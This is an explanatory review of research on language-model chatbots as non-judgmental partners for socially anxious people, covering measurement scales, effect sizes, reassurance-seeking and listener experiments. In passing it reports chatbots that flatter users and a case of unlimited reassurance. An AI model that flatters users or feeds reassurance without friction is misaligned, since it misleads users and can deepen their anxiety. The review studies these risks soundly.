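# Language models as non-judgmental conversation partners for people with social anxiety

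## What social anxiety is and how it is measured

Social anxiety is the fear of situations in which other people might judge one badly. It ranges from ordinary shyness to a disabling disorder. People who have it often say that a chatbot is easier to talk to than a person because it does not judge them. One participant in a Swedish trial of two AI-delivered therapies said it was easier to be themselves with the program than with a human listener, for whom they tend to adjust what they say (Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues, 2026, *Anna vs. Judith*).

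A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies in ordinary language. Talking to one could help a person with social anxiety in at least three ways. They may feel comfortable during the conversation, they may be less socially anxious in the days and weeks afterwards when they aren't using it, and they may have more contact with people, such as by answering the phone, staying at a party or speaking in a seminar. An improvement in one of these doesn't guarantee an improvement in the next. Someone could feel relaxed talking to a chatbot every evening and still dread lunch with colleagues, or dread it less but still avoid it.

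### From shyness to a disorder

Leigh and Clark (2018), in *Understanding Social Anxiety Disorder in Adolescents and Improving Treatment Outcomes*, treat social anxiety as a trait that varies continuously across the population. Most teenagers go through a period of heightened social fear, and social anxiety disorder is the clinical diagnosis at the upper end of the range. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, requires that social situations almost always provoke the fear and that the person avoids them or endures them with marked anxiety (criteria reproduced in the *Canadian clinical practice guidelines for the management of anxiety*). The fear must also be out of proportion to the real threat, typically last six months or more, and cause significant distress or impairment. The central fear in the disorder is of being judged unfavourably, which is called fear of negative evaluation.

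Estimates of how common social anxiety disorder is depend a good deal on how it is measured. *The cross-national epidemiology of social anxiety disorder* (Stein, Lim et al., 2017) pooled 28 surveys in which interviewers assessed 142,405 adults against the diagnostic criteria. It estimated that 4.0% had had the disorder at some point in their lives and 2.4% in the past year, with lifetime figures ranging from 0.2% in Nigeria to 12.1% in the United States. In *Social anxiety in young people* (Jefferies and Ungar, 2020), 6,825 people aged 16 to 29 in seven countries completed a questionnaire, and 36% scored above the threshold for the disorder. Half of those, or 18% of the sample, did not think they had social anxiety. The second study's rate is higher partly because its participants were younger and partly because a symptom questionnaire cannot establish whether the fear is lasting or out of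 proportion.

The disorder starts early. Stein and colleagues put the median age of onset at 14, and *Age at onset of mental disorders worldwide*, a meta-analysis of 192 studies, puts it at 13, with 79% of cases beginning by 18. It also tends to persist. Leigh and Clark cite an American study that followed adults with anxiety disorders for 12 years, in which 37% of those with social anxiety disorder recovered, compared with 82% of those with panic disorder. The disorder mostly impairs people's social lives. In the cross-national surveys, 28.6% of those with a recent disorder reported severe impairment in their social lives and 16.5% at work. Of the people it had impaired in the past year, only 38% had received any treatment, and in the poorer countries only 18% had. With so few people treated, an inexpensive listener available at any hour has an obvious appeal.

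### Why the fear persists

Social anxiety can persist even though socially anxious people meet others every day and most of those meetings go well. In 1995, the psychologists David Clark and Adrian Wells proposed an explanation that now underlies much of the treatment. Leigh and Clark's later review and *Treating social anxiety disorder remotely with cognitive therapy* (Warnock-Parkes, Wild and colleagues, 2020) both describe it in detail. Clark co-wrote both, so neither is an independent assessment.

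Suppose an employee is about to join her colleagues for lunch. She already holds herself to an impossible standard ("I must always be interesting"), believes that showing anxiety has consequences (people will think her incapable), and has an unconditional negative belief about herself ("I am boring"). Seeing the table activates these assumptions. She predicts that she will have nothing to say, and the prediction makes her anxious.

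Her attention now turns inward. She monitors her voice, her hands and the heat in her face, which makes her more aware of every anxious sensation and leaves her little attention for her colleagues' mostly friendly reactions. She therefore judges how she looks by how she feels. When her face feels hot, she imagines that it is beetroot red and that the whole table can see it.

She also uses safety behaviours, which are things people do to prevent a feared outcome, but which also stop them from learning that the outcome was unlikely. She has prepared topics in advance, keeps her answers short, avoids eye contact and rests a hand on her cheek. If lunch passes without disaster, she credits these precautions. Checking that they are working turns her attention further inward, and some of them bring on what she fears, since covering her cheek makes it hotter.

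Leigh and Clark distinguish avoidant safety behaviours, such as saying little, from attempts to manage an impression, such as preparing topics. Both seem to keep the anxiety going, but in the correlational studies and the one experiment they cite, conversation partners responded badly only to the avoidant behaviours, which can make a person look cold or bored. Prepared lines therefore do little to put other people off, and a chatbot can supply any number of them.

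After lunch, she goes over it in what Leigh and Clark call a post-mortem. Because she was attending to herself, she mostly reviews how she felt, and she concludes that the lunch was a failure. This can continue for days or weeks. Before the next lunch, she worries and readily recalls past failures, and the worry may be enough to keep her at her desk. Skipping lunch keeps the cycle going because she gets no evidence that could contradict her beliefs about it.

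Other models of the disorder also treat fear of negative evaluation and self-focused attention as central, so those parts are fairly widely accepted. The causal claims are harder to establish. Leigh and Clark found 25 studies of adolescents that bear on the model. The studies of negative thoughts support it, but they are all correlational, so they cannot show that the thoughts cause the anxiety.

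Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) is a structured treatment that changes fearful beliefs and avoidance, partly through exposure, which is planned, repeated contact with a feared situation to weaken the fear. In the version Warnock-Parkes and colleagues describe, the patient has two short recorded conversations with a stranger. She watches herself and uses her safety behaviours during the first, then drops those behaviours and focuses on the other person during the second. Before watching the recording with her therapist, she predicts how she will look, even choosing the shade of her blush from a colour chart. They then compare her predictions with the video. In later sessions, she goes out to test other predictions.

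Therapists disagree about what treatment for social anxiety should include. Leigh and Clark say their therapy leaves out social skills training and repeated exposure aimed at habituation. The ISRCTN trial registry entry *Can artificial intelligence provide effective feedback in online therapy for social anxiety?* (2026) describes a Swedish online program based on the same 1995 model, with two modules on graded exposure and one on social skills. Both treatments require patients to face the situations they fear, which generally involve other people.

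### Two questionnaires

Trials in this field mostly use two scales. One is the Social Phobia Inventory (SPIN), which has 17 statements about fear, avoidance and bodily discomfort. Respondents rate each statement from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"), for a total between 0 and 68, with higher scores indicating more severe symptoms. *Mini-social phobia inventory (mini-SPIN)*, a study of a three-item short form, reprints one of the statements: "Being embarrassed or looking stupid are among my worst fears".

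*Psychometric performance of the social phobia inventory (SPIN)* (Oladejo, Ajele and Idemudia, 2026) combined 41 studies with 21,766 participants. Most of the cutoffs for probable disorder lay between 19 and 24. On average, the scale correctly flagged 81% of people with the disorder and correctly cleared 80% of people without it. That is respectable for a screening tool, but it would produce many false positives in the general population. Of 1,000 adults, about 24 will have had the disorder in the past year if the cross-national figure holds. The SPIN would flag 19 of them, along with about 195 of the other 976, so only about one in eleven people above the cutoff would have the diagnosis. If a study recruits from the public and calls everyone above a SPIN cutoff "socially anxious", the label may be fair, but the group is not a clinical sample.

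The Liebowitz Social Anxiety Scale (LSAS) lists 24 situations, such as going to a party, giving a report to a group and writing while someone watches. Respondents rate each situation twice from 0 to 3, once for fear and once for how often they avoid it, for a total between 0 and 144. Clinicians originally administered the scale as an interview, but the trials discussed here use the self-report version. *The Development of Explicit and Implicit Game-Based Digital Behavioral Markers for the Assessment of Social Anxiety* gives the usual thresholds as 30 for separating anxious from non-anxious people and 60 for a high risk of the generalised form, in which most social situations provoke fear.

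A score of 30 is a low threshold and does not imply a severe condition. In *Psychometric properties of Lithuanian translation of the self-report version*, Zamalijeva, Petraškaitė and colleagues (2026) found an average score of 59.7 among 452 young Lithuanians recruited through Facebook groups rather than clinics. Given the spread of scores, roughly 85% of them would have reached 30, although people who volunteer for a study of social anxiety are probably more anxious than most. *Anna vs. Judith* used this threshold to admit participants without a diagnostic interview, but their average score was 73.

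Both scales measure the second of the three outcomes, anxiety outside conversations with the model. Neither measures how comfortable someone felt during a chat. The LSAS avoidance ratings come closest to measuring the third outcome, but they record how often people believe they avoid parties. A researcher who wants to know whether someone has started going to parties has to count the ones they attend.

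### Effect sizes and control groups

Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into an effect size called Cohen's *d*, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026) equate 0.30 standard deviations with 3.32 SPIN points in their sample, so one standard deviation was about 11 points. A medium effect in that sample would be five or six points, or one step down on five or six of the SPIN's 17 statements.

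For a worked example, take one group in *Anna vs. Judith*. Its average SPIN score fell by an estimated 6.63 points in four weeks. The trial's figures imply a standard deviation of about 12.2 points, so

*d* = 6.63 / 12.2 ≈ 0.54.

The waitlist control group, 34 people who answered the questionnaires but got no treatment until the study was over, showed a medium improvement. If a researcher had given these people a chatbot and measured them before and after, without a comparison group, the chatbot would have looked moderately effective.

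Part of the explanation is regression to the mean. A SPIN score reflects a person's usual level plus whatever kind of week they are having. People sign up for help, and clear an entry threshold, disproportionately in bad weeks, and when they answer again the week is on average a more ordinary one. One can estimate the size of this. If a scale's scores correlate at *r* from one occasion to the next, then with no real change

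expected second score = population mean + *r* × (first score − population mean).

Oladejo and colleagues report an *r* of 0.87 for the SPIN. If the population average were 20, a figure chosen only for illustration, a group that started at 41, as the waitlist did, would on average score 20 + 0.87 × 21, or about 38.3, the next time. Regression to the mean alone would therefore produce a fall of 2.7 points, an effect size of about 0.2. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the passage of time and repeated measurement may explain the rest of the waitlist improvement.

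Random assignment deals with this because it produces groups that should drift back by similar amounts, so the difference between them at the end estimates what the treatment added. A paper may report both a before-and-after *d* and a between-group *d*. The before-and-after *d* is nearly always larger, but only the between-group *d* is of much use for judging the chatbot's effect.

### Assistants, companions and treatment programs

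Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, an early chatbot, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by finding keywords in what the user typed and rephrasing the sentence as a question. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

For the next half century, most chatbots still relied on prewritten replies or templates. Woebot, released in 2017, used these to lead users through CBT exercises. Language models instead generate each reply, and they became widely used after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chatbot trials from before then usually tested scripted systems, so their results apply only loosely to current ones.

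Three kinds of product now matter for socially anxious users. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and do tasks, and people also confide in them. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, are built to be a friend or partner. Treatment chatbots follow a therapeutic method. All three can use the same underlying model, but they differ in their instructions, memory and limits on use, and in what the company hopes the user will do. *Anna vs. Judith* ran its treatment chatbots on a general-purpose model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers added a planning component and a "critic" that checked every reply against treatment protocols before the participant saw it, and they capped use at 75 messages a day. Someone who described a dread of parties to an ordinary assistant that same month could have been talking to the same model without the planning component, the critic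 or the cap.

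## Why a partner that does not judge might help, and why the relief might not last

A student in a seminar loses the thread of the argument. Instead of asking the lecturer to go back a step while fifteen people listen, he types his question into a chatbot on his laptop, gets a clear answer and feels better. There are several explanations for that relief, and they differ on whether it will make him more likely to speak by the following week or keep him quiet.

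### Support as a buffer

One explanation treats the chatbot as a source of support. Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, asked why people with supportive families and friends tend to be healthier, and compared two answers. Support might do people good whatever their circumstances, which is called a main effect. Or it might help mainly people under stress, by weakening the effect of stressful events, which is called buffering. A researcher can tell these apart by fitting an equation such as

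distress = *a* + *b* × stress + *c* × support + *d* × (stress × support).

A negative *c* indicates a main effect, and a negative *d* indicates buffering, which means that support reduces distress more when a person is under more stress.

Cohen and Wills found evidence for both in studies published up to 1983. They found buffering when questionnaires measured whether people believed that help suited to their needs was available, and main effects when questionnaires measured how well integrated people were in a large social network. A chatbot can be used at any hour, so its user may well believe that help is available, but using it does not add anyone to their social network.

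Someone who expects support may not see an event such as a seminar as threatening in the first place, and support may help someone already anxious calm down or find a solution. Cohen and Wills thought that information and esteem support, which is learning that one is valued and accepted despite one's faults, would help with most stressful events. They expected companionship and practical aid to help only when those were what the person lacked. Chatbots readily produce advice and accepting words, but the review covered only support from family, friends and co-workers, so it is an open question whether those words work as esteem support when nobody is doing the accepting.

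One experiment suggests that computer agents may not reduce stress as well as a human companion does. The review *Physiological Responses to Virtual Reality‐Based Stress Regulation and Relaxation Interventions* summarises an Austrian study of 56 students who spent five minutes in a waiting room before a stress task. Some had a real person supporting them, some had a computer agent in a virtual room, and some sat in the virtual room without support. After the task, heart rates were higher in the students who had the agent or nobody than in those who had the person. However, the person was in a real room, so the setting may account for part of the difference. The agent also gave pre-programmed answers, so a language model might do better. If a language model does buffer stress, access to one should noticeably lower anxiety before a presentation but have little effect on a quiet day.

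### Company that can judge

Human company doesn't always calm people. In *Presence of human friends and pet dogs as moderators of autonomic responses* (1991), 45 women did a stress task in a laboratory and again at home two weeks later. At home, those with a female friend in the room had stronger physiological reactions and performed worse than those without a companion. Those with their dog had the weakest reactions. The researchers thought the women felt that a friend might be evaluating them and a dog was not.

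Allen, Blascovich and Mendes (2002), in *Cardiovascular Reactivity and the Presence of Pets, Friends, and Spouses*, followed this up with 240 married couples, half of whom owned a cat or a dog. Participants spent five minutes counting backwards by threes from a four-digit number and two minutes with a hand in ice water. The researchers randomly assigned them to do this alone, with their pet (or a close friend, for people without pets), with their spouse, or with both. Before each task, participants said whether they expected it to be a challenge or a threat.

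Before the arithmetic, 97% of pet owners with their pet beside them expected a challenge, compared with 52% of those who were alone and 39% of those with their spouse. Among people without pets, 72% of those alone expected a challenge, but only 12% of those with a friend did. For the ice water, at least 90% of participants in every group with company expected a challenge, compared with 65% of the owners and 23% of the non-owners who faced it alone. It is much easier to do badly at subtraction in front of someone than at keeping a hand in ice water. Company seems to help people endure things, but human company seems to hurt when they might perform badly.

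People choose whether to own a pet, so the difference between pets and friends could partly reflect differences between people who own pets and people who don't. The comparison between pets and spouses is more reliable because the researchers assigned those conditions at random. In the University at Buffalo's *UB Study Shows Family Dog Better At Calming Jitters Than Spouse* (1996), Karen Allen called a pet dog a "nonjudgmental friend", much as people now describe chatbots.

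A loved one may be an especially difficult audience for socially anxious people. In *Social anxiety influences the stress-buffering potential of social presence*, Maffei, Scarpa and colleagues (2025) had 40 young women give a five-minute speech to a mock interview panel while either their romantic partner (19 women) or a stranger (21 women) sat silently beside them. The women with partners had lower heart rates during the speech (94 beats a minute against 103) but reported more anxiety (57 against 45 on a scale from 20 to 80). Within the partner group, the more socially anxious women felt more stress. No group spoke without a companion, so the study can't show whether having a partner there is worse than having nobody. It does suggest that people can feel judged by someone who loves them and says nothing, so a listener they don't expect to have an opinion might help.

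If this account is right, a chatbot's advantage over a human listener should be largest when the user could look foolish and mostly disappear when there is nothing to judge.

### Whether users really feel unjudged

Unlike a dog, a chatbot can assess a person's arithmetic in detail. "Non-judgmental" therefore describes how users perceive a chatbot, and that perception needs an explanation.

There is some evidence that people feel less judged by a machine. In five studies, Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, found that customers felt less judged by a service robot than by a human employee in embarrassing encounters. Survey respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) knew that an AI was interviewing them, and on average they rated it as impartial and the conversation as relaxed. Those ratings were above the midpoint of the scale, but we can't conclude from them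 that a human interviewer would have scored lower.

A long line of research on people's social responses to machines, however, suggests that people may feel judged by them too. In *The Media Equation* (1996), Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued that people treat computers much as they treat other people, largely without meaning to. In *Alleviating Interview Stress* (2026), Yang, Gao and colleagues gave 28 students a mock internship interview with a small humanoid robot whose words came from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. The robot encouraged half the students and made remarks such as "Don't be ambiguous" to the other half. Students with the critical robot found the interview more demanding and rated their sense of being watched at 4.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.0 for those with the encouraging one.

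In Yang and colleagues' study, students felt less watched by the encouraging robot than by the critical one, even though they credited it with more capacity to feel (5.3 against 3.7). This doesn't fit well with the common explanation that machines feel safe because people think they have no mind with which to form an opinion. At least in this small sample, the robot's manner seems to have mattered more than whether students thought it had a mind. However, the encouraging robot did not reduce students' reported anxiety or raise their confidence about interviews, so people may feel less watched without feeling less anxious, even within a single conversation.

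Other people can also judge someone for using a chatbot. *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)* (2024) examined why people hide their use of language models. In 15 of 77 cases, they feared that others would judge their personality or attitudes, and in 8 they feared criticism of their abilities. One participant hid from her boss that ChatGPT helped with her emails. A socially anxious user may therefore feel at ease with the chatbot but want to hide their use of it from colleagues.

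### Control, disclosure and practice

Chatbots also let users set the pace. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* (Shen, Liu and Yan, 2026) lists this among the features likely to attract socially anxious people, along with constant availability and the absence of direct judgment. Someone typing to a chatbot can take ten minutes over a sentence, delete it, or leave without giving a reason, none of which is possible in a seminar. Texting a friend allows most of this too. If the relief comes from controlling the pace, texting a friend should bring much of the same relief, and talking to a voice chatbot in real time should bring less. Few comparisons of people and chatbots separate the effect of the partner from the effect of the pace.

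People may also be able to tell a chatbot things that would feel risky to tell a person. *Self-Concept Clarity and Loneliness among College Students* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,145 Chinese students. Those with more fear of negative evaluation disclosed less about themselves, and those who disclosed less were lonelier. Both links were modest (standardised coefficients of about −0.16 and −0.15) and only correlational. An anxious person might say things for the first time to a listener who poses no social risk. Experiments can test how much people actually tell machines.

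The later effects of confiding in a chatbot are less clear. People become closer friends partly by telling each other personal things. *Social skills and the stress-protective role of social support* (1986) followed first-year university students for 22 weeks and found that social anxiety, social competence and self-disclosure at the start of the year predicted how their friendships and sense of support developed. Confiding in a chatbot relieves the person who does it, but it doesn't help anyone in their hall of residence get to know them. To help with human contact, it would have to make it easier for them to confide in a person next. Another drawback is that the company that runs the chatbot may keep what users write.

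People can also use a chatbot to practise conversation. *VChatter* (2025) uses generated conversation partners to simulate exposure for social anxiety. Speech-language pathologists interviewed for *Designing socially assistive robots for clinical practice* saw similar value in robots for autistic or socially anxious clients, who could "practice building a connection with less at stake". They liked that a robot responds predictably and can correct the same mistake many times, and they saw it as a step towards interacting with people. Predictability makes early practice easier but less like a real conversation. Practice has worked if the user's confidence carries over, so that they speak to more people and need the practice less.

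### Relief that rewards avoidance

People tend to repeat whatever ends an unpleasant feeling. If typing a question makes the student's dread disappear, the relief reinforces both typing and not raising his hand. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, and it is how safety behaviours become habits.

Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026), in *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, apply this to reassurance. People with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) often ask others to confirm that nothing terrible has happened. Symptoms often worsen when relatives keep answering, but relatives get tired, hedge or refuse, which limits how much reassurance a person can get. A language model answers within seconds, usually without hesitation, and the user can rephrase the question until the answer fits the worry exactly. This removes what Zaboski and colleagues call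 "therapeutic friction", the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that a person has to sit through to learn that they can tolerate it. They add that a human who answered instantly and without limit would do the same harm.

Their argument is strongest for OCD, and they say that no study has tested it. It applies to social anxiety to the extent that people use chatbots to settle doubts about how they come across to others. The Canadian psychiatrist Armstrong (2026) describes such a case in the report *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult*. "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties, began using ChatGPT at work in 2024 at her boss's suggestion. Two years later she was using it for about 90% of her professional emails. She asked whether a draft sounded aggressive, changed it and asked again. She also uploaded conversations with a man she was dating to find out whether he was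 losing interest. She could go days without ChatGPT when little in her life was uncertain, but she used it several times a day during a breakup or while applying to graduate schools.

She felt more confident while using ChatGPT, but over time she trusted her own judgment less. She knew that chatbots tend to flatter, so she told it not to sugarcoat its answers, and then asked whether it was "just saying that". She had once written university essays in a few hours after a night out, but now she would stare at the screen. Armstrong asked whether she had lost the skill or the confidence, and she decided it was mostly confidence.

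Hailey had generalised anxiety disorder and depression, not social anxiety disorder, and she kept seeing her friends throughout. One case can't establish that ChatGPT caused her decline, and she had sought reassurance from people long before. But most of her questions were about how others saw her, and socially anxious people have many such questions.

### Beliefs that a chatbot cannot test

Relief might do no harm if the fear still faded, but exposure therapists have reason to doubt that it will. According to inhibitory learning, a theory now prominent in the field, exposure creates a memory of safety that competes with the fear rather than erasing it. This works best when events contradict a definite prediction, such as when someone expects people to laugh at their question, asks it, and nobody laughs. Anything that settles the uncertainty beforehand may weaken what the person learns.

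Hlynsson and colleagues list rejection and loss of status among patients' fears, and both have to come from other people. A chatbot cannot lower a user's social standing or exclude them from a group of friends. This makes talking to one comfortable, but it also means that a pleasant conversation gives the user no evidence about whether their fears are justified, because it would have been pleasant either way.

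Some indirect evidence is consistent with this. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots*, a meta-analysis published in 2026, found no significant benefit for anxiety symptoms across eight studies, and only one study in the whole review used exposure. Its explanation is that exposure matters more for anxiety than for depression. That is plausible, but eight studies may also have been too few to detect a real effect, and the analysis covers anxiety in general rather than social anxiety specifically.

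Clinicians who use chatbots in exposure therapy have to decide what the chatbot is for. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Exposure Therapy* reports the case of a woman with panic disorder and a phobia of vomiting. During the hardest exposures, she spoke to ChatGPT in English, her second language, and answered general knowledge questions for seven minutes. Her therapist spent fifteen minutes beforehand explaining how to keep this from becoming a safety behaviour. She said her anxiety fell within seconds. A therapist would want relief that fast if the aim were to keep her in the situation, but Zaboski and colleagues would worry about it if the aim were for her to find out what happens without help.

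### What the chatbot replaces

Talking to a chatbot may take time away from being with people. In *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness*, Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne (2026) argue that using language models as friends also makes users dependent, erodes their social and moral skills, and reduces their motivation to seek out other people. In the philosophy of cognitive science, a scaffold is something in a person's surroundings that supports and shapes how they think and act. Sahebi and Parvizi-Wayne call this scaffold "hostile" because it works against the user's interests while serving those of a company that profits from the user's social difficulties.

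This argument is philosophical, and it applies more to companion chatbots than to a question typed during a seminar. The profit motive gives a company reason to encourage heavy use, but whether users lose anything depends on what they give up. Zaboski and colleagues therefore propose that clinicians rate displacement by asking what a patient has stopped doing. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours a day but has given up nothing would score zero. They also note that an influential 1998 study reported that internet use reduced people's social involvement, but the same research group later found that the effect had largely disappeared.

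If time with a chatbot replaces time with other people, it would probably hurt some users far more than others. Cohen and Wills noted that the link between social contact and survival came mostly from the difference between people with almost no social contact and everyone else. Losing a few evenings with friends to a chatbot could do more harm to someone with two friends than to someone with a dozen.

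The compensatory account reverses the order of events. On this view, anxiety and isolation come first, and people then turn to chatbots to make up for what is missing offline. Shen and colleagues surveyed 395 adult chatbot users in China and found that those with more social anxiety relied on chatbots more, though the link was slightly weaker among those who felt well supported by people close to them. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time and found the order this account predicts: anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. By contrast, in *Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 712 people in China and found no significant direct association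 between social anxiety and intending to use an AI companion. However, their model also included trust in AI and enjoyment, which could have absorbed part of the effect, and intending to use a companion is different from relying on a chatbot one already has.

Using a chatbot to compensate for a lack of company is not necessarily bad for the user. The user loses something if it replaces an evening with friends, but perhaps nothing if they would have spent the evening alone. Many socially anxious people would probably have been alone, at least at first, and a comfortable substitute might make it easier for them to stay that way.

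### The seminar, under both accounts

If the helpful mechanisms are at work, the student can word his question as badly as he likes, because nobody sees him type. He learns from the answer that the lecturer skipped a step, so his confusion was reasonable. He asks two follow-up questions he would have been embarrassed to ask aloud, then works out how to put the point in one sentence. When he is lost again the next week, he says that sentence aloud.

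Now suppose the arguments against such a partner are right. A student's heart speeds up when he thinks about raising his hand in class, so he types his question to a language model instead, and within seconds he has both the answer and relief. The next week he opens his laptop sooner. By the end of term he understands the material but has never spoken in class, and he is as sure as ever that the other students would have thought him stupid if he had.

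A little arithmetic shows why that belief survives. Say he is 80% sure that his classmates look down on people who ask basic questions. Suppose that a question would get a friendly reception 30% of the time if he is right and 95% of the time if he is wrong. (These figures are only for illustration.) By Bayes' rule, after a friendly reception,

new odds = old odds × (0.30 / 0.95).

His odds start at 4 to 1, or 80%. One friendly reception lowers them to about 1.26 to 1, or 56%, and a second lowers them to about 29%. But the chatbot answers politely whatever his classmates are like. A polite answer is almost certain whether his belief is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and he remains at 80% even after a hundred polite answers. Reading out a sentence that the chatbot has polished can also act as a safety behaviour that protects the belief.

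The chatbot can change a different belief, that the question itself is stupid, and for some students that may be the belief that matters. But this works only if the chatbot would also point out a stupid question, because praise for every question gives students no evidence about their own.

The two stories are identical for the first few minutes, and he is equally comfortable in both. Zaboski and colleagues suggest ways to tell helpful use from reassurance, and these would distinguish the stories soon afterwards. One is whether he stops when he has a question he can ask or when he finally feels all right. Another is whether he leaves the feared outcome to be tested, and a third is whether he can eventually manage without the chatbot. It also matters what he would have done without a laptop. If he would have sat confused and silent, the chatbot has not reduced his participation, and he has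 at least learned the material.

### Predictions and tests

Several of these mechanisms could operate in the same person, so a study that only gives people a chatbot and measures their anxiety can't show which one caused any change. Each design below varies one factor or tracks the order of events. The tests of reassurance adapt proposals that Zaboski and colleagues made for OCD.

| Mechanism | Prediction | Study that could test it |
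|---|---|---|
| Less threat of evaluation | Relief is greatest when users could look foolish, and shrinks if they think a person will read the chat | Randomly assign embarrassing or neutral questions, and private or monitored chats; measure anxiety during the chat |
| Control over pace | Texting a person slowly brings much of the same relief; live speech with a chatbot brings less | Cross the partner (person or chatbot) with the format (live speech or self-paced text) |
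| Disclosure without social cost | Users tell the chatbot more, and later tell people more too | Randomly assign personal or neutral chats; track what participants tell friends over the following weeks |
| Felt support (buffering) | Access to the chatbot lowers anxiety more on stressful days than on quiet ones | Randomise access by day, with several short questionnaires daily; test the stress × access term |
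| Rehearsal | Practice leads to more speaking with people, and the need for practice declines | Compare practice with equally long neutral chats; have observers count contributions in real seminars |
| Relief that rewards avoidance | The urge to ask again returns sooner after a chatbot's reassurance than after a person's | Compare matched episodes of reassurance within the same people, timing the next request |
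| No corrective learning | Reassurance just before a social task reduces what people learn from the task | Randomly assign reassurance, a noncommittal reply or no chat before a real conversation; record predictions before and after |
| Displacement of human contact | Heavier use leads to fewer meetings and calls, most harmfully for people with few contacts | Randomly assign heavier or lighter use for several months; log contact with people |
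| Compensatory use | Anxiety or loss of support comes before heavier use, and use falls when human contact returns | Measure the same people repeatedly through a change such as starting university |

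## Experiments comparing machine and human listeners

If people relax with a machine because nobody is judging them, telling them that somebody is watching should undo the effect, even when the rest of the conversation stays the same. *It's Only a Computer* describes how Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested this in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, using an animated interviewer called Ellie.

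### An interviewer with and without an audience

Ellie, an animated interviewer, appeared on a screen and asked questions aloud. The interview began with easy topics such as where the participant came from, moved on to sleep and other symptoms, and ended with what they were most proud of. Ellie nodded and offered phrases such as "I'm sorry to hear that" from a fixed library. In some sessions software chose what Ellie did next, and in others a hidden operator did. Regardless of which was in control, the researchers told a random subset of participants that Ellie was automated. They told the rest that Ellie was "like a puppet" and that a colleague in another room could see and hear them. This let the researchers separate the effect of participants' beliefs from the effect of how well the interview ran.

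The main measure after the interview was fear of self-disclosure, as the researchers call it. They took a standard questionnaire on fear of negative evaluation and reworded it to be about the interview, so it comes close to measuring whether people felt judged. A second questionnaire measured impression management, the tendency to describe oneself too favourably to look good. Participants who believed that Ellie was automated scored 16.5 on fear of self-disclosure, compared with 18.6 for those who believed a person was in control. On impression management they scored 56.3 against 59.8, a difference on the border of statistical significance. Whether the interview was actually automated made no difference to either score.

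Gratch and colleagues report the difference in fear as *d* = 0.75, which is nearly a large effect, but their other figures imply about half that. With two groups of similar size, one can recover *d* from the *F* statistic, which compares the difference between the groups with the spread inside them:

*d* ≈ 2 × √(4.90 / 130) ≈ 0.39.

The reported *F* was 4.90, and the analysis included roughly 130 people. The group averages and their standard errors give the same result, so the effect was probably small to medium.

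The researchers also analysed video of participants' faces. According to the university's own account, *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014), people showed more intense sadness when they thought only a computer was present. This is a useful check because it doesn't depend on what people say about themselves. But a sadder face could mean either that people were hiding less or that they felt worse.

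Of the 239 people recruited, 154 remained after the first exclusions. The researchers dropped 21 sessions because the operator had found out what the participant believed, and they dropped everyone who gave the wrong answer when asked whether a computer or a human controlled Ellie. Excluding people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable, since those who believed the story that a computer controlled Ellie may have differed from those who believed that a human did.

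The puppeteer, a stranger who watches from another room and speaks only through a cartoon, is not much like a friend or a therapist, so the experiment doesn't show that a machine is easier to talk to than a person one has chosen to confide in. It is decent evidence that people fear judgement less when they think nobody is observing them. One participant complained about the people listening in: "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." If the same holds for chatbots, some of the comfort of talking to them depends on users believing that no employee will read the conversation.

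### When people tell a person more

Other experiments have found that people open up more to humans. Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) mention in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* that people in their earlier work shared more information with a human than with a humanoid robot. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) changed only what participants believed, as the Ellie experiment had, but found that participants disclosed more when led to think the chatbot was a person. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that participants also found the conversation more emotionally supportive in that case.

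In the largest of the recent experiments, *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) varied both who wrote a conversation partner's answers and whether the partner was labelled human or AI. They had 492 German students swap answers to questions with a stranger for about 15 minutes. Some questions were small talk and others were increasingly personal. The stranger's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model, which had written them in advance for six fictional students.

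When participants believed they were talking to a person and the questions were personal, the model's answers made them feel closer to the stranger than the real students' answers did. The researchers think this is because the model's characters revealed more about themselves. Telling participants that the partner was an AI reduced but didn't eliminate closeness, and made their own replies shorter. All the answers were written before the conversations started, so none could respond to what a participant wrote. A live chatbot might therefore make participants feel closer, or they might recognize it as an AI.

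In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, Keung and So (2025) used a live chatbot, built on GPT-4, with 110 people in Hong Kong. Participants who expected a human counsellor rated its support more highly than those who knew it was an AI. The test statistic implies a *d* of about 0.5. (The 1.55 they print beside it appears to be a standard deviation, not an effect size.) Self-rated stress still fell among participants who knew they were talking to an AI, but the study had no comparison group that went without a conversation, so some of that fall could reflect people settling down.

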